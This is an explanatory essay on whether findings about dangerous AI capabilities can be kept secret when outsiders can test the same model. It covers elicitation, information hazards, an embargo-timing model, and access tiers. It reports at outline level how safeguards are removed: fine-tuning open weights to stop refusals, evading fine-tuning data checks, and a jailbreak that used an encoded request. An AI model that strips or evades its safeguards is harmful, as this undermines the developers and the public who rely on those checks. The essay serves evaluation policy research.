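# Can findings about dangerous AI capabilities be kept secret when outsiders can test the same model?

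## What a capability finding contains

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help people cause serious harm, or that would let the model cause such harm while running on its own. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own systems, and government institutes and independent groups run others. The result is a capability finding, which includes the claim that a given model can do a given task, the test, the method and the supporting evidence.

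Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. General-purpose models pick up abilities during training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so a developer that wants to know whether its model can break into a computer network has to test it. The paper lists nine kinds of ability worth testing for, including cyber-offence, help with acquiring weapons, persuasion, and building other AI systems. It also distinguishes capability from propensity. A model may be able to deceive people but have no tendency to do so, and checking for the tendency takes a separate kind of test, which the paper calls an alignment evaluation.

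CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, counts an impressive skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment gives very little help to an ordinary person, who has no centrifuges or fissile material, but it might help a state with reactors and trained engineers a good deal more. Evaluators call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes measuring uplift directly by comparing how people do on a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies take a long time, and the institute does not think it practical to run one for every capability of concern, so most findings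 rest on tests of the model alone.

### An invented test, from question to score

As a made-up example, suppose a group of testers wants to know whether Model K can plan complicated train journeys, which would be a harmless capability.

The question is too vague to test directly, so the testers turn it into tasks. They invent a country with sixty stations and write a train timetable for it, so that the answers cannot already be in the model's training data. They then write 130 journeys, each with at least six changes of train, and work out the earliest possible arrival for each. They set aside thirty for practice and keep a hundred for the real test.

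On a first run through the hundred, they paste in the timetable, ask for the fastest route and accept the first answer. Model K gets 31 right. A group in a hurry would stop here and report that the model is poor at planning journeys.

This group goes back to the thirty practice journeys and reads what the model wrote. Most of the failures involve trains that run past midnight. The testers rewrite the instructions so that the model lists every possible connection before it chooses one. They also write software that lets the model look up trains and keeps its notes. The software runs the model five times on each journey, throws out any plan with a train that does not exist, and submits the remaining plan that arrives earliest. With these changes, Model K, which had scored 31, gets 84 of the hundred without any retraining.

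The work that raised the score from 31 to 84 is called elicitation, which means anything testers do to bring out a model's full ability. The software around the model is called a scaffold or harness. The AI Security Institute lists the usual methods of elicitation: improving the wording of the prompt (the text given to the model), changing settings such as how random its answers are, training it further on the kind of task being tested, getting around the developer's safeguards, and scaffolding. The practice journeys matter because testers who tune their method on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model. The institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart for this reason.

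The testers then check the 84 successes. A short script confirms that each plan uses real trains and arrives no later than the target time. One tester also reads the plans and finds three that depend on a misprint, a train listed as arriving before it departs, so the testers remove them. They also give the same journeys to experienced ticket clerks. The group then publishes its result: with tools and five attempts, Model K finds the fastest route on 81 of 100 difficult journeys, compared with 64 for the clerks.

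The 81 is a lower bound. Another group with a better scaffold might reach 95, and the first group can't rule that out. The AI Security Institute acknowledged the same problem in its own work, writing that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out anything close to what a well-motivated actor could. The difference between the results of ordinary use and strong elicitation, 31 and 81 here, is called the elicitation gap.

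### The six parts

A finding like this one comes apart into six pieces, and a tester can hand over some of them and keep the others.

| Part | What it holds | In the railway test |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | What the model can do, and how well | Finds the fastest route on 81 of 100 hard journeys |
| Model tested | The exact version, and the access the testers had to it | Model K, as customers get it |
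| Tasks | The questions or assignments, with target answers | 100 journeys through an invented country |
| Elicitation method | Everything the testers did to raise performance | New instructions, a lookup tool, five attempts |
| Raw outputs | What the model produced, attempt by attempt | 500 plans and the notes that led to them |
| Check | Whatever establishes that the outputs are correct | A script, and a reader who caught the misprint |

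Real testing software separates much the same parts. An evaluation in Inspect, which the AI Security Institute built for its own tests and released as open source, combines a dataset of inputs and target answers with a "solver", which gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer", which grades it. Separate logs record the run. One sample in the documentation is as harmless as the railway example. Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, the input asks where Hannah will look for it, and the target is "pantry". The solver can be a single request to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns, with no change to the dataset.

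All six parts are harmless in the railway test, but when the capability itself is harmful, some parts are more dangerous than others. If the finding is that a model can write working attack software, the raw outputs include that software, and anyone who obtains them can use it without a model. The headline claim includes none of it. The tasks and the elicitation method fall in between, because they don't contain attack software but may save a reader a good deal of work in producing it.

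The entry for the model tested needs more care than it usually gets, because "the same model" can mean several things. Many companies keep a model on their own servers and let customers query it through an API, an interface for sending text and receiving answers. Others release open-weight models. They post the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Developers also add safeguards to keep users away from certain capabilities. They train the model to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. A company's own testers may work with a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training. A customer who puts the same question to the public version may get a refusal, which is little evidence of what the model could do without the safeguard.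 Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers inside a company have deeper access than an API can give, and an ordinary customer cannot simply repeat a finding that depends on that access.

The check varies more than any other part of a finding in how much effort it takes. The script for the railway test takes an afternoon to write. Checks in cybersecurity are often nearly as easy. In the "capture the flag" exercises that the AI Security Institute uses, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and a program can confirm whether it did. Open-ended written answers are harder to check. The institute has experts write a marking scheme, has a second model grade the answers against it, and calibrates those grades against the scores of human experts. Even so, it warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Some outputs can't be judged by reading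 them. For example, to check whether Model K can invent a good bread recipe, someone would have to bake the bread.

Two findings with the same headline, such as "Model K can plan journeys", may rest on very different amounts of work. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated and takes a few days, and the institute says it gives low confidence that the testing has reached the most advanced capabilities. The heaviest involves domain experts, sometimes includes an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

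### Owners' secrets and shared facts

The reason to withhold any of these parts is that publishing it could create an information hazard. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Data hazards come from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. Idea hazards come from a general idea, which is enough for a reader who can work out the details. Attention hazards come from pointing people to something already within their reach. Raw outputs and a detailed elicitation method are mostly data hazards, while a headline claim is closer to an idea hazard.

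Bostrom cites the camouflage that conceals troops in the field as one example of keeping information from an enemy. For AI models, this example can mislead. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter on how governments classify information, explains why. The time and place of an invasion exist because somebody chose them. The secret can be stated in a few words that anyone can understand, its owner can change it at nearly the last moment, and it expires when the invasion begins. Most importantly, an adversary cannot work it out independently and can learn it only if somebody steals it or lets it slip.

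Wartime governments had reason to guard the number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus gives off when it splits, since it bears on whether a bomb is possible, but competent scientists anywhere could measure it if they had the materials and equipment. The physicist Louis Ridenour told a US Senate committee in February 1946 that his listeners could not learn a number he had thought of and kept to himself, but that keeping the critical mass of uranium-235 from them would only amount to saying "you must find it out for yourself, without my help".

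A capability finding about a widely available model is mostly of Ridenour's second sort. Model K's abilities are not laws of nature, but all customers query the same model, so any of them can test whether it can plan a six-change journey. Critical mass never changes, however, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it serves through an API, and the finding then no longer describes anything customers can use. If the weights have been downloaded, the finding remains true of those copies, because the company can't alter or withdraw them.

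Some parts of the finding do look like owners' secrets. The hundred journeys are as arbitrary as the number in Ridenour's head, and no outsider will ever guess them, but any hundred journeys of similar difficulty would work as well. The elicitation method resembles what the chapter treats as technical information, a technique for using a fact of nature to get a result. Several techniques can usually produce the same result, so an outsider who never learns the testers' instructions may still get it with different ones.

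An objective secret can still last a long time, according to the chapter, because discovering it independently may take a great deal of effort and because others get the answer only if they ask the right question. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, told a House committee in October 1945 that other nations could solve the same engineering problems if they spent the money, labour and time. He called it "merely a case of relative speed", which understates how much the length of the delay mattered. Several years' delay in the spread of nuclear weapons was worth a great deal, though a few days' delay would have been worth almost nothing.

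The same uncertainty applies to AI models. In June 2026, White House officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main model-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Outsiders who can query or download the model can in principle test it and reach the same finding, so some people conclude that withholding the finding protects very little. Whether they are right depends on what outsiders would have to do to reach the same result, how long it would take, and which of the six parts they would still lack afterward.

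## The argument from rediscovery and a simple model of it

The argument for publishing a finding that outsiders could reach by themselves rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders can use the same model as the testers.
2. They can ask it the same question, and ask well enough to bring out the ability.
3. They can recognise a correct answer when they get one.
4. At least one person who would misuse the answer will do all this soon.
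5. Until the testers publish, defenders lack information they could use.

If all five are true, withholding the finding delays misuse only briefly, and defenders stay uninformed for as long as it lasts.

Researchers use this argument about their own work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can plant material online so that AI search tools cite it. The paper concedes that manipulators could use its measurements but defends publishing them, arguing that companies already sell this service and that defenders need the numbers to judge how serious the problem is. The researchers are withholding their content templates and tools, so they apply the argument to only some parts of the finding.

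The premise about access holds best for open-weight models. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). The premise holds less well when testers have information that customers lack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists private information that a company might give outside evaluators, including its own test results and details of its safeguards. An evaluator who can read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may be able to tell whether the model couldn't answer a question or was instructed not to. The public also can't query a model while a company is using it only internally before release, a period that worries the testing group METR in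 *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

Outsiders sometimes ask questions that testers missed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave dangerous instructions whenever users wrote the request in a simple code, which people discovered only after its release. But asking in a way that reveals a capability can be harder. An outsider who tried Model K without the elicitation might wrongly conclude that it was no good at planning journeys. The Singapore Consensus warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises the same concern about government testing institutes, whose detailed methods could help malicious actors if they leaked. A well-publicised finding also gives outsiders a question they would otherwise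 have to think of themselves.

The premise about recognising the answer is weakest where the check involves physical work, as with a biological result that needs a laboratory.

As for defenders, METR gives the example of image generators that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who know about these generators can be suspicious of pictures that might otherwise fool them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that if the public learns only that an outside review took place, people have no basis for judging whether the developer dealt with what the assessors found. However, the assessors would still report to the developer, which is often the defender with the most power to act. Withholding a finding from the public therefore doesn't have to leave every defender uninformed, so the fifth premise is too strong as stated.

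### What attackers and defenders can do with the knowledge

Before he was lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Toby Shevlane wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) with Allan Dafoe. The earlier paper asks whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than it helps people trying to stop them. It considers whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they have the skill and resources to use it, whether defenders can use it too, and whether an adequate defence exists.

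The argument from rediscovery is mostly about whether attackers would have learned the result anyway, and it leaves out whether they could use it. Some attackers could find the result themselves and others couldn't use it if they had it, so publication makes the most difference to those in between, who could use the result but not find it. A finding might be easy for the most capable attackers to rediscover and still be worth keeping from this middle group.

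In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the rediscovery that matters happens outside the scientific community. They don't accept the excuse that another scientist will publish anyway, because that scientist faces the same decision and a field can agree on a norm for both of them.

They also caution against applying the answer from computer security to AI. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the vendor can write a patch and users can install it. They think publishing AI research has a smaller security benefit, and some misuses of AI have no equivalent of a patch. This warning seems right to me for the fifth premise, which requires that defenders can act on the finding as well as want to read it.

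### Christiano's estimate and a grantmaker's survey

In 2023, Paul Christiano made a broader case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. His Alignment Research Center ran the evaluation team that later became METR. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results, their impressions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and even some details of how they built their agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps). The team had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or agent details, and he thought it should eventually release much more.

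His main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that underrates its model will spend too little on protecting it, and governments respond to capabilities they know about. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He worried about accelerating AI development, since impressive results attract investment and show researchers what to improve. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

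Christiano estimated that the harm is small, for several reasons. The people pushing AI forward hardest already know what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. The people pushing hardest are also short of chips and trained staff, which extra enthusiasm doesn't supply. Early investment uses up easy improvements that others would have made later, and Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up progress by a day, it would later slow by half a day. He also doubted that withholding ideas delays them much, since several people had independently found that models do better when they reason step by step.

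Christiano's estimate is little help in deciding whether to publish a method for getting a model to produce attack software. He was writing mainly about AI systems escaping human control, and his ratio compares better understanding with faster AI progress. It doesn't include the harm a criminal could do with a particular finding.

He considered whether a small group should act on such a judgement alone, and replied that most researchers who think about AI safety probably agreed with him. A survey from September 2023 gives this some support. A programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was about to fund better measurements of what language models can do, and asked 47 informed senior colleagues whether they thought this would be harmful. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Eleven of the 30 had said that their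 first instinct was to feel torn.

The officer chose the sample, told recipients about wanting to launch the programme, and did not make the survey anonymous. The officer also had influence over funding in the field, so some people may have been reluctant to object. The survey also asked about funding measurements in general, rather than whether to publish a particular dangerous result.

One undecided respondent thought evaluations might create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding to an alarming result. Another leaned positive but worried about paying for large training runs that would make models better agents. Other critics feared that developers would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites an Anthropic experiment in which training a model on descriptions of a bad behaviour sometimes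 made the model more likely to behave that way. A published description of a threat could therefore do harm through future training data, even if no criminal ever read it.

### How much time an embargo buys

Computer security researchers have tried to put the choice between silence and disclosure into numbers. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who has just found a flaw in widely used software. If they disclose it, attackers exploit machines whose owners are slow to patch, at a cost he calls C_pub. If they keep quiet and nobody rediscovers the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker does rediscover it, there is a period of secret exploitation, costing C_priv, and then the public phase as well. With p as the probability of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

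p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the two losses are equal, p has to be above one half. Rescorla thought rediscovery was unlikely, and so doubted that disclosure did any good.

For an AI model, it helps to add time and a separate benefit to defenders. Suppose adversaries rediscover a finding at a rate of λ a year, and the testers are considering an embargo of T years. The chance that the secret still holds after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over the whole embargo gives the expected time for which the secret holds:

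D = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ.

Let h be the harm per year when adversaries know the finding, and b the benefit per year when defenders know it. Publishing today means that both groups know for all T years, which costs hT in harm and brings bT in benefit. Under an embargo, adversaries know for an expected T − D years, so the harm is h(T − D) and defenders get nothing. The embargo does better when

hD > bT.

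If an embargo lasts one year and one adversary has a 10% chance of rediscovering the finding in that time, the rate λ is about 0.105 and D is about 0.95 years. With fifty such adversaries working independently, any one of whom is enough to cause the full harm, the rates add up to about 5.27 and D drops to 0.19 years, or roughly ten weeks. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes the same kind of calculation for hackers racing to find a software flaw, where each hacker's chance of being first equals their share of the combined rate. Its own analysis uses a simpler formula.

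Now suppose that b is 0.3 times h, a figure invented for the example.

| Independent adversaries | Chance the secret lasts all year | D in years | Better choice when b/h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.95 | Withhold |
| 10 | 35% | 0.62 | Withhold |
| 30 | 4% | 0.30 | Almost even |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.19 | Publish |

With ten adversaries, at least one will probably rediscover the finding within the year, but withholding it is still better by a wide margin. Probable rediscovery therefore doesn't justify publishing by itself. The decision also depends on how soon adversaries would find it and how much defenders could have done in the meantime. A year's embargo would be worthwhile even against fifty adversaries if b were only a tenth of h, but no embargo would be worthwhile if b were larger than h, because D can never exceed T.

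The 10% is also invented. CyberScoop reports estimates for software flaws from under 6% to about 20%, but these are the chances that anyone at all reports the same flaw again, so they can't simply be multiplied by a number of adversaries.

A year may be the wrong length to consider. The gain from each extra day of embargo is h times the chance that the secret still holds, and the loss is b. The best time to publish is when the gain equals the loss, after ln(h/b)/λ years. Against fifty adversaries, with b/h at 0.3, that is about twelve weeks. So the table's last row is an argument against a year of secrecy, but in this model some shorter embargo is better than publishing today whenever h is larger than b.

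*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* also treats disclosure as a matter of timing, with a planner who decides how long a vendor has to patch a flaw before it becomes public. In an early version of that model, neither immediate disclosure nor permanent silence was best, according to Ozment in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. This was partly because a deadline makes vendors work faster, an effect the simple model leaves out.

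### When the assumptions fail

The fifty adversaries' rates add up only if the adversaries are independent. If they are all waiting for the same new technique, and it has a 10% chance of appearing this year, then fifty of them are no faster than one and D goes back to 0.95. Ozment raised this problem with Rescorla's analysis, noting that a burst of newly found flaws may mean that someone has discovered a new way of looking for them. Shared techniques make a period without rediscovery more likely, but they also make it more likely that others will soon reach the finding the same way the testers did.

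The result depends just as much on the assumption that any one adversary can cause all of the harm. That might be true of someone who would post the method online. But if each of the fifty would keep the finding private and do a fiftieth of the damage, the embargo prevents about 95% of the year's harm, the same as with a single adversary. The number of people who might rediscover a finding is therefore not very informative without knowing what they would do with it.

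The rate is unlikely to stay constant either. Many people try a new model in its first weeks, which would make early rediscovery more likely, and better tools could raise the rate again later. For software, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) plots the chance of rediscovering a flaw in the Chromium and Firefox browsers against the time since the first report, without assuming a constant rate.

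Testers who don't know the rate will undervalue the embargo if they calculate D from the average rate. Suppose they think it equally likely that they face one adversary or fifty. The average of the two values of D is 0.57 years, but D calculated from the average rate is only 0.35 years. The second method gives too little weight to the possibility that hardly anyone is looking, which raises the expected time.

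The model also assumes that harm continues at the same yearly rate after publication, but publishing some findings leads to a repair. Suppose a company would fix the problem three months after the testers published, and would otherwise withdraw the AI model at the end of the year without learning of the problem. Leaving aside any other benefit to defenders, publishing results in a quarter of a year's harm, while silence results in about 0.05 of a year's harm with one adversary and 0.81 with fifty. If the testers can tell the company privately and get the same repair, they may avoid most of the harm from either choice.

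Finally, defenders may need months to act on a published finding, which makes early publication less useful, and adversaries may need months to reproduce it, which makes publication less harmful. Both delays depend on which of the six parts the testers release. Suppose that publishing only the headline claim raises the single adversary's yearly chance of success from 10% to 40%. The expected life of the secret then falls from 0.95 years to 0.78, which adds about 0.17h of expected harm. If the headline gives defenders at least two-thirds of the full 0.3h benefit, they gain at least 0.2h, and the testers should publish it. Publishing everything would provide the full benefit but add 0.95h of expected harm.

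## Which kinds of model access let outsiders repeat a test

The argument from rediscovery assumes that outsiders can use the same model as the testers. Some outsiders can reach the model only through a chat website, while others have the weights on their own machines. The kind of access makes little difference to the tasks or the check, since outsiders can write both without Model K. But it determines which version they can test and how much elicitation they can do, which affects the outputs and the score.

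| Access | Who has it | What they can repeat | What stops them going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat product | Anyone with an account | Some raw outputs, and a rough version of the headline claim | Refusals, message limits, no scaffold of their own |
| API | Paying customers | Most of a harmless finding, with their own elicitation | Refusals, filters, account monitoring |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers of developers that offer it | The same, with further training as extra elicitation | Checks on the training data, any remaining filters |
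| Vetted access with fewer restrictions | Chosen outside evaluators and government institutes | Most of a dangerous finding | Short deadlines, missing information |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Potentially every part, for that model | Computing power, data and skill |
| Helpful-only version | The developer and selected testers | Every part, without refusals | The developer decides who gets it |

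### Chat websites and APIs

A visitor to Model K's chat website could paste in the timetable and ask for a route. They would probably get about 31 journeys right, as the testers did in their first run, because the website doesn't let them connect the model to their own software. They would also have to type 500 requests to try each of a hundred journeys five times, and the company may cap how many they can send. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that such caps can leave a tester with too few results to be statistically significant.

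A customer with API access can write a short program to send all 500 requests and can build a scaffold like the one the testers used. That is enough to repeat the railway finding or improve on it, as long as the company keeps the same version of Model K available after releasing a successor.

A customer who tries to repeat a dangerous finding also runs into safeguards. A refusal is easy to notice, but Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that some closed models have hidden guardrails, so the model stops being useful for security work and the user can't tell why. They write for Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, and their blog post is weak evidence of how common this is. Still, a customer who met such a guardrail could wrongly conclude from a low score that the model lacked the ability. *Expanding External Access* suggests showing evaluators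 the model's raw reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from a real limit.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that better prompts miss. It can also weaken refusals, so companies usually check what customers train on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers got past these checks. It also reports that in early 2025 Google's cloud service placed no restrictions on the data customers could use to fine-tune two of its Gemini 1.5 models, though the policy may have changed since. A developer that offers fine-tuning may therefore be giving customers a model much closer to the testers' version than it intends.

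### Testing without the safeguards

Official testers often don't use the version that customers get. A developer can give them a helpful-only version, or the same model with the filters around it switched off. Testers want this because a test of the public version measures the model and its safeguards together, and a determined attacker may get past the safeguards. A customer who sends the same tasks to the public version is therefore running a different test.

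Even vetted testers may not be able to repeat everything the developer did. According to *Expanding External Access*, outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers rarely have time to build a new scaffold or rerun a failed test.

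Developers have reasons to be careful about this access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists security risks identified through workshops and interviews with 39 experts, including stolen login details and access that stays open after a test ends. An attacker who stole a tester's login would have the version without safeguards and would no longer need to get past the safeguards on the public version. Google supported the work, and the paper covers only closed models. Hurel and colleagues think these worries have led to a bad outcome in which developers restrict access and evaluators lack the information they need.

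Safeguards can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then tested a modified version that no longer refused and had extra training in biology. It beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

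The score of zero reflects what a user gets by simply asking, and the higher score is closer to what someone could get by modifying the model. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report scores from both before and after they add safeguards. Both scores are needed to tell two cases apart. A model that scores high before safeguards and low after may be safe enough to offer through an API, but releasing its weights would be dangerous. A model that scores low before safeguards but also refuses very little may be safe to release, though the developer should fix the refusals before building a more capable model.

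A survey from early 2025 found that OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave scores from both before and after safeguards were applied. Anthropic gave only scores from before, and Google's Gemini 1.5 report gave only scores from after. A reader comparing the companies could have mistaken a difference in what they tested for a difference in how dangerous their models were.

The two scores also help show whether outsiders could repeat a finding. A large drop between them suggests that safeguards are keeping ordinary customers from getting the result. But the score after safeguards is a lower bound on what an attacker could get, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. That score should be reported with a note on how hard the testers tried, or readers may mistake a few plain requests for a serious attempt. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details are too sensitive to publish,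 and propose that companies give these to government testing institutes.

### What open weights change

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users or ban accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that anyone with the weights can often reverse the model's refusals. An outsider can also run the model as many times as they can afford.

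Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make gpt-oss-120b if OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. They imitated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software, making a version that almost never refused and training it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

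The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. The modified model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models scored about the same. The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

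The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The released version had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

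The researchers also tested three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one test and with all three models on another, but was clearly ahead on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. The other models had no extra training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the "High" level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

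Someone who downloaded gpt-oss and tested it on cybersecurity would have got nearly the same result as OpenAI's researchers. In biology, they would have needed to modify the model first, and matching the full result would also have taken data that novices probably couldn't assemble. Wallace and colleagues described their procedure only in outline and kept the modified weights private, so outsiders with the open weights would still have had to modify the model themselves. An outsider might also have got better results than the researchers, who used simple scaffolds and limited training data.

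Safeguards on newer open models have interfered less with testing. AISI found that they barely interfered when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity in 2026. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, The Decoder reports. For models like these, cybersecurity scores with and without safeguards should be nearly the same, so an outsider with the weights has little need for a helpful-only version.

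### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting access to a closed model does less to protect a finding about it once an open model with similar abilities comes out. People who download the open model can't repeat the finding exactly, but someone who wants to do harm can get similar help from it. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough limit on how long restricted access protects a finding.

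Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months on its index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI said the true gap might be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because companies don't always release their best closed models.

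In July 2026, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also didn't claim that open models would catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose cyber abilities had jumped sharply that April.

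Newer estimates fall in much the same range:

- In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, the top open model on its cyber index, as reported by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
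- In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability because the leading models improve quickly. CAISI, the American government's testing unit, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Results also depend on the test set-up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that Epoch AI and CAISI use simple, standard software for their comparisons rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

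Many people who can download the largest models can't run them. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading models within a year. An attacker can also pay a hosting company to run the larger model. So someone with a home computer may have to wait longer to repeat a finding than a government or a well-funded criminal group would.

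To add the lag to the embargo model from the previous section, suppose only one adversary can get past a closed model's safeguards, but an equally capable open model comes out after five months and gives 49 more adversaries access. If each still has a 10% chance of finding the result in a year, the secret's expected life during a one-year embargo is 0.58 years, compared with 0.19 years if all fifty had access from the start. With the benefit to defenders still at 0.3 times the harm, the best time to publish is between eleven and twelve weeks after the open model comes out. By then, all fifty adversaries have access to a model with the dangerous capability, but most of them haven't found out how to use it.

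The five months in this example start when the closed model is released. If the testers finish two months later, restricted access protects their finding for only three more months. Protection can also end early if attackers bypass the closed model's safeguards or steal its weights. A lag averaged across many tasks may also be wrong for a particular dangerous task, which an open model could learn much sooner or much later.

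### Terms of use and honest testers

Developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers from seeking dangerous outputs or trying to get around safeguards. A university researcher who breaks these terms under her own name could lose access to a model she needs for her work or face a legal claim. A criminal using a false name has much less to lose. The terms therefore discourage honest testers more than malicious ones, which makes it more likely that whoever rediscovers a dangerous finding will misuse it.

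Licences for open-weight models have a similar weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers often can't enforce them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. A company is far more likely to notice a breach by a researcher who publishes her results under her own name.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed a safe harbour for research of this kind, in which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. This could let more defenders find problems without helping attackers much, since attackers already ignore the terms. Telling defenders from attackers would be hard, because a good-faith test of a dangerous capability can look just like an attempt to misuse it. A safe harbour also wouldn't stop the model refusing requests,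 so a protected researcher might still be unable to repeat an official result unless the developer gave her the same version the official testers had.

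## How often separate searchers find the same thing

No one appears to have measured how often separate groups reach the same capability finding. The closest well-measured case is software flaws, because vendors often record who reported each flaw and when. In terms of the six parts, a flaw found with Model K's help is a raw output, not a finding about the model's capability. But the records can still show how likely people are to find the same thing when they search the same material separately.

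### Two estimates from 2017

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it to the developer, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. Most of these had one duplicate report, but one had 11.

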